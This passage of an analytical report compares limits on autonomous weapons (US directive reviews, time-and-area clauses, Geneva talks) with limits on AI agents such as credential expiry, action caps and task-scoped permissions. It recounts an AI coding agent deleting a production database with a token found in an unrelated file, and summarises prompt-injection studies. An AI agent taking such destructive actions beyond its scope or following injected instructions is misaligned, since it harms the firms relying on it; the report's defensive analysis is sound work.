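| Human judgment | the design includes the necessary features | demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
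| Testing | plans are in place | tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | the design makes them less likely and less harmful | engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and someone monitors it for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | lawyers have completed a preliminary review | lawyers have completed a full review |

Before formal development, the officials must also verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Scharre welcomes this addition because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. A substantially modified weapon must go through both rounds again.

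Horowitz describes the review as a simple checklist, based on existing rules, that any weapon should be able to pass. He says it still makes senior leaders take an extra look at weapons that might cause concern, and gives troops more reason to trust them. The review also matters for responsibility, because three identifiable people have approved the weapon and can't easily say later that they did not know what it did.

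It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019, when the policy was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo review. DefenseScoop (2023) asked again after the rewrite, and a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. There may have been few candidates for review, and program managers may also have avoided anything that would need it. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department saw the original process as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons.

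### Exemptions and the waiver

Senior review is not required for four uses:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks that leave very little time or come in overwhelming numbers. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people.
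3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed vehicles or vessels without a crew, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

The exemptions for defensive weapons let a ship's crew use the Phalanx without approval from three officials in Washington. They are more dangerous to people than the word "materiel" suggests, because an aircraft counts as materiel even with a pilot inside. Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for defense against sudden or massed attacks may be legitimate, although it mistakenly describes the exempt weapons as semi-autonomous.

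The 2023 text widened these exemptions. Scharre explains that the 2012 policy exempted a supervised weapon only if people were in the same place, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The weapon can now be elsewhere, connected to the base or ship by a network. The 2023 text also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which isn't restricted to sudden or massed attacks. Scharre observes that the Navy could now put a system like Aegis, the air-defense system on its warships, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.

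When operators supervise a weapon over a network, an enemy can also cut them off from it by jamming the network during the attack the weapon is supposed to repel. The exemption still makes sense if the weapon stops when it loses contact, but the text does not require that.

The department must record its reasons whenever it treats a weapon as exempt. Scharre compares this to a box that a program has to check, so that nobody can forget to ask whether a weapon needs review.

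The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 directive, the reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but the 2023 version replaced "and" with "or", so any one of them can now request it. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit for waivers.

The waiver covers only the senior approvals and the conditions attached to them, so it is narrower than critics sometimes imply. A waived weapon should still undergo testing and a legal review, which separate paragraphs require. But no senior official outside the program has to confirm that the results are good enough, at a time when the program has strong reasons to hurry.

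### Testing for "sufficient confidence"

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be tested, even if it is exempt from senior review. Testers examine the hardware and software, attempt cyberattacks on the system, and analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the system does that nobody designed it to do. If the system is later changed, they check that its critical safety features still work. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it using new data.

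The 2012 policy said that these measures should "ensure" that weapons work as expected and are robust enough to minimize failures. The 2023 text says that they "will provide sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch counts six uses of the new phrase, which the 2012 policy did not use. The 2023 text still uses "ensure" to introduce the section on testing.

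The new wording is probably more honest. If a munition makes no mistakes in 300 independent trial engagements, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 percent. More trials would lower that figure, but never to zero. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble combat, where an enemy is looking for conditions the testers missed.

It is more worrying that nobody outside the Pentagon knows how much confidence is sufficient, because the directive gives no number. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which could settle the matter if the thresholds are strict. It also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This is reasonable, since only a weapon that never fired would be perfectly safe, but someone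 still has to decide what is acceptable.

Confidence also requires enough testers. The directive gives a large role to the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic testing. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

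### Objections from Human Rights Watch

Five days after the 2023 directive took effect, an unnamed Pentagon official answered questions from advocacy groups. Human Rights Watch published the answers with its own objections. Horowitz later addressed some of the same points.

| Objection | Reply | How it compares with the text |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" replaced "shall", which indicates a legal duty | The unnamed official: the change only follows the department's style guide | The style guide does tell writers not to use "shall" |
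| An "unintended engagement" is now force *against* the wrong target, not force that results in damage to it, so some harm to civilians may no longer count | The unnamed official: the change was meant to broaden the term | The definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which answers much of the objection |
| The text no longer mentions "loss of control" to unauthorized parties | The unnamed official: "control" raised questions about how it differs from "judgment" | Other passages still require protection against interference by unauthorized parties |
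| Nobody can see whether or how the reviews take place | The unnamed official: no comment on individual weapons | The directive does not require anyone to publish a review |
| The directive prohibits no weapon, not even one that targets people | Horowitz: correct, but a weapon that cannot be used lawfully would fail its legal review | Both are right about the text |

The objections to changed wording are fairly weak, because most of what Human Rights Watch missed is elsewhere in the document. The objections about secrecy and the lack of any prohibition are much stronger.

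Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Horowitz does not support one, but he admits that showing software can judge whether a person is a combatant would be much harder than showing it can recognize a ship. Careful reviewers might therefore reject nearly every weapon that a ban would cover. The ban would matter most in an emergency, when the deputy secretary could waive the review but not the ban.

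### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the defense secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive.

No news report up to 2 December 2026 mentions the Pentagon issuing the new text. The Pentagon may be three months past the deadline, or it may have finished the text without publishing it. With no replacement published, the January 2023 directive is presumably still in force, and nobody outside the government can say what the update changes.

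The memorandum describes the president's aims only in general terms. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean a shorter review or more exemptions. But it calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. It does not tell the Pentagon to drop the senior review or the human-judgment rule.

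The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive. Pentagon rules had previously required an update or cancellation only within ten years. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the new schedule as the first fixed revision cycle for the policy. Frequent revision should help the directive keep up with AI. But a weapon takes years to develop, so it could receive its first approval under one set of rules and need its second under quite different ones.

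Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the president signed the memorandum. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons to get host countries to restrict American bases or flights. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

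The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to pursue autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to unite the armed forces' scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### The Senate draft

Congress could write the directive's main rules into law, which would stop a defense secretary from removing them without Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this on 10 June 2026 in its draft of the annual defense authorization act for 2027. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

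According to Liang, the draft would write the two-stage review and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

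Liang presents these requirements as an attempt to explain what human judgment involves, while NOTUS reports that the draft does not spell it out. Both descriptions seem fair, because the draft lists what a weapon must let people do but not which decisions they must make themselves.

The requirement that operators be able to intervene could change US policy considerably. Horowitz's missile, which nobody can recall after launch, satisfies the directive as he reads it. It would probably not satisfy the Senate draft unless a timer or another automatic shutoff counts as a way to end the attack. In June 2026, the National Assembly's European affairs committee had the same disagreement over whether control before launch is enough.

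The House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed version that would require the Pentagon to update its own policy and would leave it more discretion. Congress had not finished the defense act by early December 2026, so the Senate committee's rules were still proposals.

### Anthropic's contract limits

A supplier can also try to limit what the military does with its product. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove contract terms that barred their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures unprecedented against a leading US technology company. Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than the directive, which does not use the term "fully autonomous"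 and prohibits no autonomous weapon. Anthropic had reason to want its own limit because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive the directive without asking a supplier, but the Pentagon also had reason not to let a company decide which lawful missions its forces could carry out. The June memorandum favors the Pentagon's position, requiring agencies to make sure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which US forces depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

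## Limits of time and place

A weapon that looks for its own targets normally gets a limited time and area to search. The French Committee wants every employment framework to state both limits, and the US directive has required both since 2023. Commanders need these limits because they decide before the weapon attacks, sometimes hours before, and the situation can change in between.

A commander who launches a munition at nine o'clock may have studied drone footage taken at eight. The munition compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of the target. If refugees have stopped beside a radar in the meantime, the munition could still attack because the radar still fits the description.

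The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a similar example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army temporarily uses a civilian bus to move soldiers, which makes the bus a military target, but the bus returns to purely civilian use before the autonomous weapon strikes. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A shorter mission would also help, because there would be less time for the bus's use to change.

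A large area makes the problem worse because analysts can't study it as closely as a small one. They might check every building on one hillside before a launch, but not every building in a province. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that people who use these weapons probably won't know "who or what will be struck, or when and where". Tight limits on time and place largely determine the "when and where", but they help with the "who" only indirectly, by leaving analysts less ground to examine.

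Limiting the area also has a technical purpose, because it helps to keep the weapon in places where existing test results still apply. Tests measure how a weapon performs in particular surroundings, and a seeker that works well over open desert may do badly in a town. The Department of Defense requires its officials to monitor for changes in a weapon's operating environment that call for more testing.

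### How time and area multiply the risk

A calculation with invented figures shows how the two limits work together. Suppose a weapon searches 25 square kilometers for 2 hours, and objects that resemble its target, such as trucks that look like missile launchers, appear at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometer per hour. On average, the weapon will encounter 0.02 × 25 × 2 = 1 of these look-alikes. If it has a 5 percent chance of attacking each one, it will make an average of 0.05 wrongful attacks per mission, or one in every twenty missions.

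Halving both the area and the time reduces the expected number of look-alikes the weapon encounters to 0.02 × 12.5 × 1 = 0.25, and the expected number of wrongful attacks to 0.0125, or one in every eighty missions. The risk drops to a quarter because the number of encounters is proportional to area multiplied by time.

This calculation assumes that look-alikes appear at a constant rate, that the weapon encounters all of them, that its errors are independent of one another, and that it carries enough munitions to attack everything it mistakes for a target. None of this is quite true in practice:

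- **Constant rate**: A road that is empty at dawn may be full of trucks on market day, so an hour at the wrong time can be worse than two hours at the right one.
- **Independent errors**: Software tends to repeat its mistakes. If it confuses one model of farm truck with a launcher, it will probably do so every time. The average could still be 0.05, but most missions would then have no wrongful attacks and a few would have several.
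- **Enough munitions**: A weapon with a single warhead can't make a second wrongful attack, so the calculation somewhat overstates its risk.

The fixed 5 percent chance of error also doesn't account for the commander's information becoming outdated during the mission. If the chance of error instead starts at 5 percent and rises by 5 percentage points an hour, it averages 10 percent over the two-hour mission, which gives 0.1 expected wrongful attacks. Over one hour it averages 7.5 percent, and with half as many encounters the expected number is 0.0375. Halving the time therefore cuts the expected number by more than 60 percent, so time limits matter most where the situation changes quickly.

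Smaller missions are also less likely to find the real target. A commander might make up for this by sending four munitions one after another, each for one hour over half the area. Together they would cover the same ground for the same time as the original mission, and under the original assumptions the expected number of wrongful attacks would again be 0.05. The four missions improve on the original only if the commander checks the area again before each launch and cancels if civilians have moved in, so much of the value of a short mission comes from the chance to make that check.

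### The US time-and-area clause

The 2012 version of the US directive limited only the duration of an attack. Scharre notes that the 2023 text added a geographic limit and left room for further constraints. Testing, training and doctrine must now give sufficient confidence that weapons will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get input from its operator.

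The clause is part of the directive's general policy, so it also covers weapons exempt from senior review, such as the Phalanx gun. For weapons that do need review, three senior officials must verify, before formal development begins, that the design complies with the clause.

Scharre correctly concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, but the directive, like the French definition, sets no maximum for either. A commander could still order a search of a whole province for a month. The clause does much more to protect people from a weapon that exceeds its orders than from orders that are too broad.

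The rule on human judgment may fill part of this gap. A Congressional Research Service primer, reprinted by Danzin in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, explains that judgment over the use of force means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used. Choosing the area and duration is therefore part of the judgment the directive requires. A commander who picked a province and a month without considering who lives there would arguably not have exercised that judgment.

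An area limit is harder to guarantee than a time limit. A munition needs accurate position data to stay inside its area, and an enemy can jam or falsify satellite navigation signals. An onboard clock is much harder to interfere with, and the munition will eventually run out of fuel in any case. Setting both limits is therefore sensible even when one looks sufficient.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC argues that the law of war already implies limits of time and place. Its reasoning appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of talks held in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. They must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects, which they can hardly do if they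 launch the weapon for an unlimited time over an unlimited area.

The ICRC therefore treats limits on duration, area and scale as part of a minimum that every autonomous weapon must meet. It does not propose maximum figures. It points out that the draft before the delegates set no maximum area or duration, and that armed forces already work within limits on duration, area and scale when they use any weapon. It argues that because the measures were already so general, states should not weaken them further by making them optional.

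The idea was not new to the delegates. The same expert group had said in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December 2025, was more specific. It called on states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". (LAWS here means roughly what the US directive calls autonomous weapons, and not only the fully autonomous weapons that France rejects.)

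By the September session, the chair's text no longer mentioned the number of engagements. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored, and the ICRC denied that it merely duplicated the reference to scale. The calculation above supports the ICRC. Limits on time and area reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks, but by an amount that depends on rates nobody knows exactly. A limit of two engagements means at most two wrongful ones, whatever the rates are.

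Other delegations disagreed about how strict the measures should be. Canada said the right measures depend on the context and that states should not have to apply all of them together. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional. A duration that suits a gun defending a ship would make little sense for a munition over a city, but a state could cite "context" to justify almost any duration. The draft could have required commanders to set and record a limit for every mission but let them choose the figure.

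Singapore objected to a different proposal, that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate cited air defense, where threats arrive within seconds and a human could not intervene meaningfully. This is a good objection to constant supervision, and it makes limits of time and area more important, because they work without anyone intervening during the attack. Singapore also noted that the law requires commanders to make a reasonable forecast of a weapon's effects, not a perfect prediction. A forecast for the next hour over one valley is much easier to justify than one for the next month.

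### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair said the report specifies how people are to exercise control and judgment and lists relevant measures. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

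Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what the final version lost. The list includes references to predictability and reliability, but not limits on time or area. Losing those references still matters for time and area, because a commander who doesn't know how often a weapon makes mistakes has no sound way to decide how long it should search.

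The report then went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed to start negotiating such rules, but the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

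*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions and that each state should choose its own controls. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty.

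The decision does not change commanders' obligations. No treaty yet specifically requires a commander to limit how long or over what area an autonomous weapon may search.

### Expiring credentials

The closest software equivalent of a mission time is a credential that expires. A credential is a secret, often a long string of characters called a token, that a program presents to show that it may use a service. The service rejects expired tokens, so an agent with a one-hour token loses access after an hour unless a person or another program issues a new one.

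Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. A one-hour token works for an hour at most, while a permanent one works until somebody notices the theft. Expiry also removes access that people forget to revoke. If a firm hires an agent service for one audit in March, the agent should not still be able to read the accounts in July.

An agent's information also goes stale. An invoice agent might look up a supplier's bank account on Monday and pay on Friday, after the supplier has changed banks. But an agent can usually look up the account again in a fraction of a second, just before it pays, whereas a munition without a radio link can't receive updated information about its target area. Requiring agents to check again before each payment therefore solves this problem better than a short time limit does.

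A mission time is also meant to reduce exposure to mistakes, but expiry is much less effective at this because an agent can take many actions in a short time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent takes 60 actions a minute and that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. In 10 minutes it takes 600 actions, and the expected number of harmful ones is 0.6. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 45 percent.

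A cap of 20 actions reduces the expected number to 0.02. To get the same result with a time limit, the firm would need a credential that expires after 20 seconds, which few services support. Temporary credentials from Amazon's cloud service, for example, last at least 15 minutes, which is enough for 900 actions at one action per second.

Limits on clock time work better for weapons than for agents because the outside world largely determines how many look-alikes a weapon meets in an hour. A faster processor on the munition does not make more trucks drive past. An agent, however, mostly sets its own pace. At the 58.5 decisions a second that Shaw measured for one customer's agents, 10 minutes would allow 35,100 actions and about 35 harmful ones at the same error rate. If a firm upgraded to a faster model, the same time limit would allow more actions.

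A time limit becomes useful again if the firm also limits the agent's speed. Two actions a minute for 10 minutes allows 20 actions, the same as the cap. Unlike a plain cap, the speed limit gives a person watching the agent time to notice that something is wrong. But it also makes the agent slow, which defeats much of the purpose of having one. Slowing down only the risky actions, such as payments and deletions, is probably a better compromise.

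### Caps on actions, money and records

Capping the number of actions an agent can take limits harm, as capping the number of engagements would for a weapon. The cap works even when the estimated error rate is wrong, as it often will be for agents, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions may make the same mistake in every action. If it has misread the refund policy, all 600 refunds could be wrong, rather than the estimated 0.6. With a cap of 20, at most 20 would be wrong.

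A cap on actions is not enough by itself, because one action can do very different amounts of damage. Reading a purchase order is an action, and so is deleting the entire archive of orders. Firms need to count money and records too:

| Cap | What it limits well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | a long series of small mistakes | one action that does great damage |
| Money spent | large payments and repeated small ones | damage that costs nothing to cause, such as deletion |
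| Records read, changed or deleted | bulk copying and bulk deletion | a change to one very important record |

Each day, the invoice agent from the first section might be allowed to make up to 20 transfers, worth at most 10,000 euros in total, and read up to 50 supplier records. These figures are also invented, and a real firm would base its limits on what the agent needs on an ordinary busy day. The agent needs no cap for the case in the last row of the table, such as one altered bank account, because it can only read the supplier register.

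Caps can also be too tight. A coding agent may need to open 300 files to understand a program before it changes one line, and a cap of 20 on all its actions would stop it before it could make the change. It is better to allow many reads and few changes. But an agent can leak what it has read, so the firm still needs a separate cap on reading confidential records.

An agent can exceed its limits if the enforcement point counts its spending or actions incorrectly. For example, an agent with 1,000 euros left in its budget might propose two 800-euro payments at the same time. If the enforcement point checks both against the budget before recording either, it will allow both. It has to reserve the money before allowing each payment. It must also use one counter for all copies of the agent, because five copies with separate limits of 20 actions can take 100 actions in total.

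A cap, like a short mission, helps most if someone reviews the results before the next round starts. If a firm automatically restarts its agent after every 20 actions, the agent will reach 600 actions in 30 rounds, and the expected number of harmful actions will again be 0.6.

### Where an agent's effects end

Several kinds of software boundary resemble an area limit. A sandbox lets a program run without touching the rest of the computer. A network boundary lists the addresses an agent may contact, and a folder boundary lists the files it may open.

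Like an area limit on a weapon, a sandbox without a network connection prevents harm by restricting what the agent can reach. An agent that analyzes a copy of last year's sales figures in such a sandbox can ruin the copy but not the original. The sandbox may even be a stronger limit, because a munition whose navigation fails can still leave its permitted area.

Most useful agents, however, need a connection. An agent has to reach the bank to pay an invoice, and a shared code repository to deliver a repair. The boundary then determines which systems the agent may contact, but its actions on those systems can have effects outside the boundary. If the agent deletes a file in a shared folder, the synchronization software may remove the file from every colleague's laptop within seconds. If it adds faulty code to a repository that publishes automatically, customers in other countries may be running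 that code a few minutes later.

Weapons can have distant effects too. A strike on a power station inside the area can cut off electricity to a hospital well outside it. But blast and fragments weaken with distance, so an area limit on a weapon still protects most of the people outside. An error that is copied from one laptop to others, such as a file deletion, does the same damage on each of them.

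In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost the production database its customers relied on. According to an account its founder, Jer Crane, posted online, an AI coding agent was working in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume, using a token it had found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but the hosting company accepted it for other operations as well. A single call, which Crane said took nine seconds, deleted the database and the backups on the same volume.

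A ten-minute credential would not have helped, since the deletion took less than ten seconds. Neither would a cap of 20 actions, because the deletion needed only one call, or a spending cap, because it involved no spending. The incident is therefore strong evidence against relying on time limits. It is also a warning against counting actions without considering how much each one can destroy.

A cap on records could have stopped the deletion, but only if the enforcement point had counted correctly. A call to delete a volume names only the volume, not the thousands of records on it, so software that counts the items named in a call would have counted one. The enforcement point has to treat deleting a container as deleting everything inside it, and refuse the call if it can't find out how much the container holds.

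The agent was supposed to work only in the staging environment, but that boundary failed because a file it could read held a credential for the production system. When a firm decides which folders an agent may open, it also decides which systems the agent can reach, because people often leave passwords and tokens in files. Two easy precautions are searching those folders for credentials before the agent starts and keeping a backup with a different provider, under a credential the agent cannot read.

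## Limits of mission, target and purpose

A munition can stay inside its area, finish within its two hours and still attack the wrong thing. Commanders therefore also limit what it may attack and under which conditions. People who deploy AI agents can similarly restrict which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, but they have much more trouble restricting what the agent uses those tools for.

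### What an employment framework contains

In guideline G6 of its April 2021 opinion, the Defense Ethics Committee wants command to define an employment framework for every mission of a partially autonomous weapon. The framework is meant to "transpose doctrine", or in other words to turn the general rules for a type of weapon into orders for one use of it. G6 lists the contents in a single sentence without defining them, so some interpretation is needed. For the munition that hunts air-defense radars, the items might look like this:

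- The target is what the munition may attack. Command can name individual objects, such as three radars that a drone has photographed, or a class, such as every radar of one model.
- The space and time limits are the box it may search and the two hours it has to do so.
- The constraints are presumably conditions that apply throughout the mission, whatever the munition finds. Command might rule out any attack within 500 meters of a hospital.
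- The engagement rules state when the munition may use force against a target it has found. It might have to wait until the radar transmits, because a silent one could be a wreck.

Engagement rules can also depend on behavior. For example, a vehicle might become a target only if it enters a prohibited zone. The Committee suggests that people might accept such an attack, even if someone may be inside the vehicle, as long as there are sufficient guarantees against collateral damage.

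Under G6, nobody should ever operate such a weapon without a framework, either. The weapon therefore has no permission to attack anything until it is given one, and a framework for one day's flight does not cover the next day's. The weapon's general field of employment is a more permanent limit above the mission. Under Guideline G18, command can modify an assigned mission, but anyone changing the general field of employment must first go through a regulated technical and operational process.

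The list in G6 doesn't include the reason for a mission. Orders to people usually give the reason, so that a lieutenant who finds the bridge in the orders already destroyed can work out what to do instead. The Committee doesn't explain the omission. A weapon that revised its targets to suit the purpose of its mission would come close to the fully autonomous weapons that France renounces, so leaving the purpose to the commander is probably safer.

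### Target type and setting in the US directive

The Department of Defense directive (text of January 2023) also limits weapons by target and setting, though not in a single list like the one in G6. The exemption that covers the Phalanx gun, for example, applies only to supervised defense of crewed sites and vessels, against materiel targets, during a sudden or massed attack.

If any of these conditions fails, the exemption no longer applies. For example, if a crew wanted the gun to fire by itself on small boats loitering near a harbor, three senior officials would have to approve that use. The boats are materiel and the ship has a crew, but no attack is under way.

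The directive gives no reason for allowing only materiel targets. Presumably equipment is easier to recognize than a fighter in a crowd, and shooting at the wrong piece of equipment doesn't always kill someone.

The rule that a substantially modified weapon needs a new senior review also limits targets, because a large enough change in the intended targets, missions or surroundings triggers a review. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses.

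### Why narrow target classes work

Limiting a machine to a narrow class of targets protects other people and objects if the machine can recognize that class and few protected people or objects resemble it. The number of look-alikes can matter more than the quality of the sensor, as a calculation with invented figures shows.

Suppose a seeker recognizes 95 percent of the targets it meets and mistakes 1 percent of everything else for a target. In a stretch of desert with 2 enemy radars and 10 other objects, it will on average pick out 1.9 radars and 0.1 other objects, so about 95 percent of its choices are right. In a town with 2 enemy trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, a seeker with the same error rates will on average pick out 1.9 enemy trucks and 10 civilian ones, so only 16 percent of its choices are right.

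In practice it would do worse in the town, because an enemy truck may be the same model as a civilian one. An air-defense radar is easier to recognize because it gives off a distinctive signal, and so is a missile skimming the sea toward a warship, because few other objects share its speed and path. People are the hardest targets to judge, because matching shapes in a camera image is not enough. The Committee notes that the right decision about an armed person depends on the context, the rules of engagement and "weak signals" from the surroundings.

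A narrow target class still allows some mistakes. An enemy can build decoys, and if both armies use the same model of radar, recognizing the model does not establish whose radar it is. Commanders then have to rely on the other items in the framework, for example by drawing the box so that it contains no friendly radars.

### Tool lists, argument conditions and read-only access

The simplest comparable limit for an agent is a list of the tools it can use. If the invoice agent has no tool for deleting files, a forged invoice can't get it to delete one. But the list restricts little if one of the tools is general, such as a command line that can run almost any program.

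Permission to use even an ordinary tool can be too broad. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, compared their system with a defense that picks the tools a task needs and removes the rest. That defense stopped fewer attacks than Progent, and agents using it completed fewer tasks. The researchers attribute this to the all-or-nothing choice, since a tool is either missing when the agent needs it or available for every possible use.

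Progent instead puts conditions on a tool's arguments, the details the agent fills in when it calls the tool. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, much as G6 forbids a mission without a framework.

Read-only access limits what an agent may do to a resource. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) uses a read-only folder as its example of a rule that ordinary software can enforce easily. The paper distinguishes resource scoping, which limits the files and services an agent can use, from task scoping, which limits the jobs it may do. Resources are easier to limit because people can list and group them, whereas a job such as "draft a financial report" has no obvious list of permitted steps.

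The paper therefore recommends firm rules for resources, with plain language as a convenient way to write them. For example, a user might allow access to everything about one project except the financial folders. A language model would translate this into a list of folders, which the user would check before it took effect. The proposal is sensible, but the paper leaves testing the translation to future work and concedes that people may miss subtle mistakes when they check.

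### Permissions for a single task

Companies usually grant permissions by role. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, explains that working out new permissions for every task was never feasible for human employees. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and grant only what the task needs. Noyan trained a small language model to do this by choosing from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

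Progent uses a language model to write more detailed rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. If the list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, the model proposes rules that allow the agent to read email and post the summary. A separate program then checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval.

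In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that web access is usually granted for a type of action, such as transferring money, without specifying the amount or the recipient. A cap doesn't fully solve this, because an agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499 under a $500 cap.

In their system, called PAuth, the bank works out for itself which payment the task implies. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a $1,200 credit card balance from an account at another bank:

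1. Both banks receive the request with the user's digital signature, so the agent cannot alter it.
2. A language model at the paying bank translates the request into a short program. Fixed software derives from it the one transfer to expect, which is a quarter of the balance, paid to the card company.
3. The card company sends the agent the balance in a signed form that the agent cannot change.
4. The agent requests a transfer and attaches the signed balance. The paying bank calculates $300 and compares.

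A request for $301, or for $300 to someone else, goes to the user for approval. The method assumes that the card company gives the correct balance and that the model translates the request correctly. It also reveals the user's request to every service involved.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, takes the order of steps from the user's request so that untrusted text cannot change that order. Shi and colleagues report that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how well the agent completes tasks.

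### What the tests blocked and what they cost

Agents without such limits often follow hostile instructions, though how often depends heavily on the model and the attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two modes. On average, 90.55 percent of attacks succeeded when the agent chose its actions step by step, and 79.05 percent when it planned first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Using other attacks, Shi and colleagues found two models that followed the hostile instructions less than 7 percent of the time with no added defense.

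*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separated a model's mistake from the harm that follows. Five small models worked on tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and read text containing hostile instructions. The test recorded each model's next request and submitted it under a broad credential and under credentials limited to the task, so any difference in the outcome came from the permissions and not from the model's randomness.

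| Study | Test | Effect of task permissions | Cost in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | two sets of simulated attacks | successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | agents completed about as many tasks as before |
| Hagverdiyev | 128 scenarios | harmful actions fell from between 8.9% and 37.8%, depending on the model, to zero | after a refusal, agents continued safely in 53.9% to 100% of cases |
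| Sharma and colleagues | 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them | all 634 calls needed the user's approval | 29 of the 100 tasks, as first worded, also needed approval |
| Noyan | 100 tasks at a fictional company | 84.4% of risk-weighted permissions removed, against 27.9% with role limits alone | 21% of tasks lacked a permission they needed |

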